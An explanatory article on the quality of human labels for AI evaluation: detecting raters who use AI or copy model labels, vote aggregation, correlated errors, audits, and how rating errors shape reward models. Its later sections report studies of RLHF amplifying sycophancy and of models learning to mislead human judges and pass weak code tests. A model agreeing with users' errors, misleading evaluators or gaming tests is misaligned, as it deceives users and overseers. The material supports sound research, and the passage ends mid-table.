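Prolific offers an automatic check for AI use on free-text questions, which looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs. In the company's tests, 98.7% of the answers it flagged involved AI. This figure depends on how much AI use the tests included. If half of the test answers involved AI, the check's flags would be correct about 88% of the time in a study where 9% of answers involved AI, and only about 43% of the time where 1% did.

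The check is also unsuitable for most fact-checking. Prolific tells researchers to switch it off when participants have to look things up, because they will then have legitimate reasons to switch tabs and paste. A team could instead record what raters paste and look more closely when it is a finished paragraph of reasoning rather than the web link or short quotation from the cited page that the task requires. The team would need to tell raters about the recording before they start.

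Typing records also help detect agents. In *Estimating the threat*, checks of these records performed best of the 12 tests, catching every run in which a commercial agent worked alone and flagging none of the 211 people tested in person. Prolific advises researchers against adding their own typing-speed checks because these wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. The checks that performed well used other signs besides speed, including uniform rhythm, too few keystrokes and unusual pasting.

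The evidence also conflicts on hidden instructions, which software can read but people cannot see. Prolific says these instructions do not reliably distinguish humans from AI, citing a 2020 paper that predates today's agents. In the 2026 tests, fewer than 2% of people failed the hidden-instruction checks, compared with more than 40% of the commercial agents. The checks are therefore worth adding to help detect agents, though they will not catch a rater who types a question into a chatbot.

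### Detecting copied labels

When raters submit only labels, there is no writing style or typing to examine for signs of AI use. Comparing raters with one another does not solve the problem, because those who copy the same model agree closely. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the team requesting the labels first have a model label the same items, then measure whether raters agree with one another beyond what the model's labels can explain.

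Suppose three raters judge eight claims. Ana and Ben check each claim, while Cal copies a model:

| Claim | Model | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | True |
| 2 | True | True | True | True |
| 3 | True | False | True | True |
| 4 | True | False | False | True |
| 5 | False | False | False | False |
| 6 | False | False | False | False |
| 7 | False | True | False | False |
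| 8 | False | True | True | False |

Ana and Cal each agree with Ben on six of the eight claims, so ordinary agreement cannot tell them apart. To calculate the new score, the team takes the claims that the model called true and those it called false separately:

1. Among claims 1 to 4, Ana and Ben give the same label to three of four, or 0.75.
2. The team compares Ana's label on each of these claims with Ben's labels on the other three. Five of these 12 comparisons match, or 0.42. This is the agreement to expect from how often each rater says "true" within the group.
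3. Ana's score for the group is 0.75 − 0.42 = 0.33. Claims 5 to 8 give the same result, so the overall score is also 0.33.

Cal also matches Ben on three of claims 1 to 4. But Cal says "true" to all four, so nine of the 12 comparisons across different claims also match. Cal's score is therefore 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, and it is also 0 for claims 5 to 8. Ana and Ben both rejected claim 4 although the model accepted it, which suggests that they had information the model lacked, while Cal's answers add nothing to the model's labels. If the team did the same calculation on all eight claims together, Ana and Cal would both score 0.29.

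The published method draws these comparisons at random and uses many raters. If there are more than two possible labels, it also learns from the data which pairs of labels count as agreement.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers labelled by people recruited through Prolific. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4's labels on every item, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common label. The team's own labels came from a separate run of GPT-4. The AUC, here the chance that a real rater scores higher than a simulated cheater, averaged 0.85 for the new score and 0.70 for the best of the older methods. In the worst tenth of trials, the new score had an AUC of 0.77 or less, compared with 0.45 or less for the older methods.

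On three datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the improvement was only 0.01 to 0.02, because the older methods already did well. The simulation may also have made detection easier than it is in practice, where raters might copy only the difficult items or change a few answers. Some of the original raters counted as honest may have used AI themselves. Even with an AUC of 0.85, a cheater outscores an honest rater about 15% of the time, so a low score is a reason to review someone's work but not proof of copying.

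A greater difficulty for truth labels is that the method needs raters to know things the model does not. Zhang and colleagues designed it for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts set the standard. On factual claims, a careful rater and an accurate model will usually give the same answer, which leaves little to measure. Suppose half of the claims are true and careful raters are right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. A careful rater's expected score is about 0.27 if the model is right 70% of the time, but only 0.06 if the model is right 95% of the time. With 100 labels per rater and one comparison for each, chance typically moves the score by about 0.05, so careful raters would be hard to distinguish from raters who copy the more accurate model.

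The score is therefore most useful on claims that current models often get wrong, such as those about recent events or obscure people. The team doesn't need model labels for every item. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, labels for half of the items were enough to beat the older method without conditioning, and sometimes a fifth was enough. If the team doesn't know which model raters might be using, it can calculate the score with several and take the lowest. It should collect the model's labels at the same time as the human ones, because a later version of the model may give different answers from those a rater copied.

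## Combining answers and estimating the error that remains

After removing the work it doesn't trust, a team usually has several ratings for each claim and must combine them into one label. Most teams take the majority vote. How much this helps depends on how often each rater is right and on whether raters tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five raters judge a true-or-false claim and each is right with probability p. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of the five are. Five raters contain ten possible groups of three and five possible groups of four, so

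P(majority is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the probability that a majority is right is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, or about 84%. If each is right only 40% of the time, it is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317, or about 32%. For any odd number of raters n, each right with probability p, the probability is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k above n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n.

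| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

This is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty if voters are competent and independent. When voters do worse than chance, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

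Voting helps most on moderately hard items. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of people matching photographs of unfamiliar faces, found the biggest gains on items that individuals got right about 70% of the time. People make few errors on easier items, so voting has little to correct, and when individual accuracy is near 50%, the crowd is only slightly more accurate than its members.

A rater's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a vote will work, because accuracy varies from claim to claim. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half of the claims and 45% of the time on the other half, which are popular myths, for an average of 70%. A majority vote of five raters is right on 99.9% of the easy claims but only 41% of the myths, so its overall accuracy is also 70%. With nine raters, overall accuracy falls slightly, to 69%.

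### Shared errors and the effective number of raters

In the example with the myths, raters' errors are correlated, because a claim that fools one person is likely to fool the next. To measure this, a team takes claims with known answers, records a 1 for each wrong rating and a 0 for each right one, and calculates the correlation between every pair of raters. If the average correlation is ρ, the effective number of raters is

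n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten raters with a correlation of 0.3 have an effective number of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, so the average of their ratings is only as precise as the average of 2.7 independent ones. Hiring more people from the same pool soon adds little precision, since at this correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

The best measurements of correlated errors so far come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority answer of 100 people as ground truth. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy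 would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

Kohli estimates that people do better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. This estimate uses ten simulated labels per item, drawn from the pooled answers of the 100 annotators, so it doesn't account for mistakes that particular people share because they use the same sources or hold the same politics.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The raters who fell for myths have an error correlation of about 0.3. Another group could have the same average accuracy and correlation, but with everyone repeating one person's answer on a random 30% of claims and judging the rest independently. A majority of five from this second group is right 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.837 = 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the group that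 believes the myths. As the groups grow, the majority's accuracy rises towards 91% in the second group and falls towards 50% in the group that believes the myths. A team therefore needs to know which claims its raters get wrong together as well as how strongly their errors correlate.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared two AI systems using ten AI judges, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21. In one category of questions, the difference between the systems was significant in 79% of samples when every vote counted as a separate observation, but in only 52% when each question counted once. When a team calculates a margin of error, five ratings of each of 200 claims should likewise count as 200 observations, not 1,000.

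Mixing different kinds of judge can help. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading commercial ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. Three of the commercial models did better on their own, at 93.3%, so diversity did not fully make up for weaker judges. Adding raters from a second country or platform might help similarly, but this experiment did not involve people.

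### When raters copy the model under test

Errors that raters share do the most damage when the model being scored makes them too. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 true-or-false items, and the model is truly right on 80% of them. The answer key is the majority vote of five independent raters, each right 70% of the time.

The key is right on 83.7% of items, whether or not the model is. The model scores a point whenever it matches the key, which happens when both are right or both are wrong:

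0.8 × 0.837 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 0.702

The model's score is therefore about 70%, ten points too low, because the key's own mistakes cost it more points than they give it.

Now two of the five raters copy the model's answers, while the other three still judge for themselves:

1. On the 80% of items where the model is right, the key starts with two correct votes and needs one more. At least one of the three independent raters is right with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.
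2. On the 20% where the model is wrong, the key starts with two wrong votes, so all three independent raters have to be right. The probability is 0.7³ = 0.343.
3. The key's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.343 = 0.847.
4. The model matches the key on 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.657 = 0.910 of the items.

| Items out of 10,000 | Nobody copies | Two raters copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, key right | 6,695 | 7,784 |
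| Model right, key wrong | 1,305 | 216 |
| Model wrong, key right | 1,674 | 686 |
| Model wrong, key wrong | 326 | 1,314 |
| Key's accuracy | 84% | 85% |
| Model's measured score | 70% | 91% |

The score rises by 21 points, although neither the model nor the key has changed much. If a third rater also copied the model's answers, those answers would win every vote and the model would score 100%.

Copying also distorts comparisons between models. A model as accurate as the one the raters copied, but with different mistakes, would score 71% on the second key. A more accurate model, right on 90% of items, would score 78%, still 13 points below the copied model. GPT-4's score rose for a similar reason in Schroeder and colleagues' theme-labelling experiment.

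A team that knows its key's accuracy can test for this. If the key and the model make independent mistakes, the model's true accuracy on true-or-false items is

(measured score − key's error rate) / (1 − 2 × key's error rate)

For the first key, this gives (0.702 − 0.163) / 0.674 = 0.80, which is correct. For the second, it gives (0.910 − 0.153) / 0.694 = 1.09. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the key must share some of the model's mistakes. But a result below 100% doesn't rule out copying. The conditioned agreement scores of Zhang and colleagues can help find the raters responsible.

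### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, even if one is nearly always right and another is guessing. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the raters' reliability and the correct labels together, without an answer key:

1. Take the majority vote on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers. Record how often the rater says "true" when the provisional answer is true, and how often the rater says "false" when it is false.
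3. Recalculate the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to raters with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The weights in step 3 follow from the odds. If a rater is right 90% of the time on true and false claims alike, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A 60% rater's vote multiplies them by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Suppose one 90% rater says "false" and three 60% raters say "true". If true and false were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the claim is false are 9 to 1.5³, or about 9 to 3.4, which is a probability of 73%, even though a majority vote would call it true.

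Recording each rater's accuracy separately on true and false claims protects against raters who mark everything "true". If 90% of the claims are true, such a rater is right 90% of the time. But since they say "true" just as often when a claim is false, the method gives their vote no weight.

Separate records need more data. With six truth levels, the full method must estimate 30 numbers for each rater. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that this method often overfits small datasets, meaning it treats chance patterns as real. A simpler version uses one accuracy figure per rater.

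All versions of the method assume that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Without an answer key, the method scores raters by their agreement with other raters, which is why *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls it "a popularity contest for labels".

This method can favor a group of raters who make the same mistakes. Suppose three of five raters take every answer from the same website, which is right 60% of the time, while the other two work independently and are each right 80% of the time. In step 1, the group of three wins every vote. In step 2, its members therefore match every provisional answer, while the two better raters each match only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of them. Step 3 gives nearly all the weight to the group, and repeating the steps changes nothing. The final labels are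 60% accurate, although either of the better raters alone would have been 80% accurate.

A bloc can do this without being a majority. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, combined the answers of 13 AI agents to 160 multiple-choice questions. Six of the agents ran on the same weak model and were right less than half the time. Majority vote got 62.4% of the answers right, while Dawid and Skene's method got 50.0% and ranked the weak agents as the most reliable. On simulated agents with independent errors, the same method beat majority vote, 99.2% to 97.8%.

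Counting each bloc as roughly one vote raised accuracy on the real agents to 71.6%. But in random smaller groups whose largest bloc was also the most accurate, this correction did worse than majority vote 84% of the time. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish cases where the correction helps from cases where it hurts without known answers. With just 20 known answers, picking the best agent gave about 80% accuracy.

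People rarely differ as much as these agents did, and 20 questions are too few to identify the best person in a crowd. Gold questions can still show whether a suspicious bloc is right more or less often than everyone else, which the team needs to know before it changes any weights.

Weighting raters by reliability also helps little if they all make the same errors. In Kohli's study, Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between majority vote and what independent judges would have achieved. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that more sophisticated methods struggle to beat a simple majority consistently. A sensible approach is to start with the majority labels, calculate the weighted labels as well, and have an expert check the claims on which the two differ.

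### Surprisingly popular answers

When most raters believe a myth, both majority voting and reliability weighting will usually confirm it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking raters what percentage of other people will give each answer, then choosing the answer that turns out to be more popular than they predicted.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the method with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, lies east or west of Los Angeles. It lies to the west, but many people say east. Suppose 30% of raters know the right answer and expect only 15% of people to agree with them. The other 70% expect 10% of people to say "west". The average prediction for "west" is

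0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

In fact, 30% of raters said "west", more than raters had predicted, so the method selects it as the "surprisingly popular" answer. The method works because people who know the truth often know about the common mistake too, while those who make the mistake assume nearly everyone agrees with them.

Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, Prelec and colleagues made 21.3% fewer errors with this method than with majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the one topic for which they used Mechanical Turk. Most predictions on those questions were close to an even split, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

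Rutchick and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of sports results and elections. Among students predicting football games, it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for majority vote. Among the fifth of students who knew most about football, it was slightly more accurate than majority vote, at 60.2% against 59.0%. But among people who merely rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about politics, it did worse than majority vote.

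For AI answers, the method should work better on familiar misconceptions, such as the coughing myth, than on invented details. A rater who knows that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack has probably met people who think it does, but someone who happens to know that a date is wrong has little reason to expect others to get it wrong. Asking the second question also takes time, so a team could limit it to claims it suspects are popular myths.

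### When disagreement should stay in the data

A majority vote turns a 3–2 split and a unanimous verdict into the same label, although they deserve very different levels of trust. For five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, and claims that are equally likely to be true or false, the figures are:

| Vote | Share of claims | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
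| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A 3–2 majority is no more reliable than a single rater. Keeping the vote counts lets a team collect more ratings where they are most useful, and lets later users leave out the weakest labels.

Chance alone produces many 3–2 splits here, so a split doesn't prove that a claim is unclear. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad labels, which call for different remedies. The examples below apply their categories to truth ratings:

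| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater overlooks a wrong date | Outvote or retrain the rater |
| Ambiguous instructions | Nobody told raters whether a rounded figure counts as true | Rewrite the instructions and collect new ratings |
| Missing information | "The emergency number is 911", with no country given | Add the country or drop the claim |
| Subjectivity | "This is the best introduction to chemistry" | Keep the claim out of a factual answer key |
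| Wrong kind of rater | A chatbot answers a task meant for people | Remove the answers |

Disagreement is worth keeping in the middle three cases because it shows that the claim, as written, has no single correct label. Labeling it by majority vote would penalize models for a flaw in the question. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers blamed raters for low agreement and refused to pay them, which doesn't fix an unclear task.

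To find out which source is responsible, they suggest letting raters say that an item is impossible to judge and giving some raters the same item again later. Few teams repeat items this way. A search they cite covered more than 80,000 language-technology papers and found only 56 that reported doing so. Collecting more ratings can also help. If raters get a clear claim right 70% of the time, the split should settle near 70:30 as ratings accumulate, while a lasting even split suggests a problem with the claim or a widespread misconception.

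A vote share measures how many raters agree with a claim, not how true the claim is. If 70% of raters say that Reno is east of Los Angeles, the claim is still false. A team that publishes vote shares needs to explain this.

### Auditing a random sample

None of these methods shows how many of the final labels are wrong, so experts have to re-check a random sample to estimate the error rate. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications that used human annotation reported an error rate.

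If experts find 14 wrong labels in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 7%. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, so the team also needs a confidence interval. The exact 95% interval runs from about 4% to 11%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of samples.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise against the textbook confidence interval for the error rate, which is unreliable when errors are rare. If experts find no errors in 50 labels, the textbook formula gives an error rate of zero with no margin of error, while the exact interval extends to about 7%.

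The textbook formula can still provide a first estimate of how many labels to check. For a guessed error rate p and a margin of m either way, the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For an error rate of 7% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.02², or about 626 labels:

| Margin either way | Guessed error rate 3% | 7% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 125 | 278 | 545 |
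| 2 points | 280 | 626 | 1,225 |
| 1 point | 1,118 | 2,501 | 4,899 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. A pilot of about 50 labels can supply the guess, and free software by Klie and colleagues then calculates the exact number of checks. If the sample makes up a large part of the dataset, the team can check fewer labels. For a set of N labels, the adjusted size is n / (1 + (n − 1)/N), which reduces 626 checks to about 386 when N is 1,000.

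Teams that only need to accept or reject a batch can check even fewer labels by using acceptance sampling, a technique from manufacturing. They set a maximum number of errors in advance. For example, a team might check 100 labels from a large batch and accept the batch if no more than four are wrong. This rule accepts about 95% of batches with a 2% error rate, but only about 2% of batches with a 10% error rate. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can require up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate, but it doesn't give later users an estimate of that rate.

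The team should draw the sample at random from the final labels, including unanimous ones. Picking suspicious labels finds more errors per hour but gives a biased estimate of the total. Claims from the same AI answer are likely to go wrong together, so sampling one claim per answer is safer. Experts should judge each claim before seeing the crowd's label, since raters tend to accept suggestions. Even then, the audit measures disagreement with the experts, who also make mistakes.

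An overall error rate can hide a higher rate in one subject. If 40 of the 200 labels are medical and eight of those are wrong, the medical error rate is 20%, with an interval from about 9% to 36%. Anyone who wants to report on medicine separately needs a larger medical sample.

An audit can also expose raters who copied a model if the team compares the wrong labels with that model's answers. In the copied-label example, the key's error rate is 16% without copying and 15% with it, so the error rate alone would not reveal the copying. But in a sample of 200 from each key, the model's answers would match about seven of the 33 wrong labels without copying and about 26 of the 31 with it.

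## What rating errors do to preference data and reward models

Majority votes and audits work well for labels such as "true" and "false", but preference data has fewer safeguards. Teams often collect only one rating per pair of answers, so no other ratings can outvote a careless one before the reward model is trained on it. The damage from rating errors depends mostly on whether they consistently favor the same kind of answer.

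### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function converts the difference between the reward scores of answers A and B into the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a score 1.39 higher for A gives 80%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, so if raters prefer A 80% of the time, the difference moves towards ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

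Suppose a random 15% of those labels come out the wrong way round. A then appears to win

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71%

of the time, and the difference shrinks to 0.90. Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, but they cannot push it past 50% unless they affect more than half of the labels. With enough data, the reward model still ranks A above B.

Biased errors can reverse the ranking. Take a false, confident answer and a true, plain one. Raters who check the facts choose the true answer 95% of the time. Those who don't check choose it only 35% of the time, because the other one reads better. If a share c of the raters check, the true answer wins

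0.95c + 0.35(1 − c) = 0.35 + 0.6c

of the votes, which is exactly half when c is 25%. If fewer raters check, the reward model learns to favour the false answer, and more data only makes that lesson firmer. With 10% of raters checking, the true answer wins only 41% of the votes, and taking majority votes would lower its share further. Raters working outside their expertise may vote like those who don't check, however hard they try.

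The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × r) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. The table applies this to a model that starts out giving the false answer 30% of the time and the true one 70% of the time:

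| Raters | Votes for the true answer | Score difference, true minus false | False answers after training, β = 1 | False answers after training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped labels | 80% | 1.39 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 15% of labels flipped at random | 71% | 0.90 | 15% | 0.5% |
| Only 10% of raters check | 41% | −0.36 | 38% | 73% |

Pushing harder makes up for random errors, but it amplifies biased ones.

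### How often raters agree on preferences

Researchers and crowd workers in Bai and colleagues' project agreed 63% of the time. If each pair had one correct choice and both groups made independent errors at the same rate, about one label in four would be wrong. That probably overstates the error rate, because many pairs are so close that neither choice is wrong.

A later test found even less agreement. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people on Prolific compared pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues' project. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.12 if the two options win equally often.

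Neither figure shows whether subject experts would do better. MultiPref, the dataset on which Zhang and colleagues tested their score for copied labels, can help answer this because two ordinary raters and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. If experts agree with one another much more often than with ordinary raters, the two groups probably apply different standards or notice different errors, and adding ordinary raters will not bring their judgments closer to the experts'. If agreement is equally low within and between the groups, many pairs are probably close calls, and paying for experts may improve the labels little.

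Wu also tested whether raters notice when their choices are switched. In four of each participant's 20 comparisons, the next page showed the rejected response as the chosen one and asked for a reason. Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps. One participant chose a response that linked Lucifer's name to Venus, the morning star, but after the swap praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other response, which called Lucifer a planet.

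The 91% figure makes written reasons weaker evidence that a rater chose carefully, because people can write a plausible defence of a response they rejected. It is not an error rate for preference labels, since normal projects do not swap people's choices.

### Random flips in practice

To measure the effect of random errors, Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving between these two rates, at 22% for an 80% preference and 25% for a very weak one.

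Accuracy, the usual quality measure, hardly changed. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay the same while the gap between the scores shrinks. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, as an example of errors going unnoticed. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, but nobody found it until someone inspected the data by hand, months after release.

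Errors on close pairs did more damage than errors on pairs with large score differences. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest differences. Human raters are also most likely to waver on close pairs, so tests that spread flips evenly may understate the harm. However, Wu flipped every close pair, while a rater who guessed would get about half of them right.

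Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks. When half of the labels were flipped, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the faulty reward model's scores for its picks rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. The faulty model's scores also correlated more strongly with response length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels.

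### Confident wording hides factual errors

The worked example assumes that confident wording wins over raters who don't check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this directly. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Prolific workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 of them carefully themselves. The table gives the share of outputs marked as factually wrong, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer:

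| Style | Marked wrong by workers | Marked wrong by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers rated about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between their figures of 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three outputs and could be chance. The gap between workers and researchers on assertive outputs is far too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

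Lack of time is a more likely cause of this result than inattention. In a related test, Hosking and colleagues paired a normal response with one written for a different prompt, and workers rated the mismatched one lower more than 97% of the time, which suggests they were paying attention. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the task paid £0.60 per pair and median earnings were over £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven types of error.

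A separate group of workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did, and assertiveness correlated with the quality scores at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation does not prove that tone alone raised the scores. Either way, a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score assertive answers higher.

Later tests of reward models found a similar weakness. The RM-Bench benchmark pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and varies their style, mainly length and formatting. In its hardest condition, the incorrect answer has the more polished style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading reward model from 2024 preferred the correct answer 71.9% of the time when the styles matched but only 42.1% in the hardest condition, which is worse than guessing. The paper's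 own model, with less than a third as many parameters, scored 95.0% and 86.5% in the same two conditions. Better data can therefore remove much of this bias.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the HH-RLHF preference data. They used GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs that were not used to fit it, about the same accuracy as a large reward model trained on the same data.

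A single feature changed a response's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped a response win. Training can enlarge an edge as small as 56% to 44%. In the idealised calculation with β = 5, that edge would raise the share of answers that endorse a user's error from 30% to 59% if nothing worked against it. In real data, raters' preference for truth does work against it, so the outcome depends on which preference is stronger. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023, to select responses and for training, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

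The strongest challenge to the claim that raters reward flattery came in October 2026 from a team at Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a correct user is not sycophantic. They had an AI grader assess whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader had matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

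| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Responses equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, contested factual claims | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right. In HH-RLHF, this preference is much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, is the exception, with the strongest preference on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not teach flattery in all cases, although a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model that agreement is generally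 rewarded.

Their main comparison omits users who state a false fact, the case that matters most for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues tested that case on public reward models. They took questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and added a user's wrong guess or an unfounded objection to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models scored the endorsing responses higher on average.

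Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the claim that training amplifies whatever tilt the reward model has. It does not show that the tilt came from human raters, because the team did not examine the data used to train the reward models.

Shapira and colleagues also work out when raters' choices create such a tilt. For a given prompt, take every pairing of a response that endorses the user's error with one that corrects it, and convert the endorsing response's chance of winning into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model favours endorsement on average exactly when the mean of these log-odds is above zero. A majority of narrow wins is not enough. Suppose endorsing responses win 60% of the votes in nine pairings out of ten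 and 1% in the tenth. The mean is

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

so the reward model slightly favours correction. A few blatant errors that nearly every rater rejects can offset many mild preferences for agreement.

The tilt may come partly from raters judging answers to their own questions, as they often do. A rater who holds a misconception may write it into the question and then prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that having someone else rate the answers would weaken this effect, but they did not test this.

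### Training that made wrong answers more persuasive

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human approval could make a model better at fooling people without making it more accurate. In one task, a model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Its rewards came from either a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes or a task-specific one built from people's judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how human evaluators checked code.

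Thirty-five people hired through Upwork judged the answers to reading questions. They could see the passage, had three minutes per answer, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
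|---|---|---|---|
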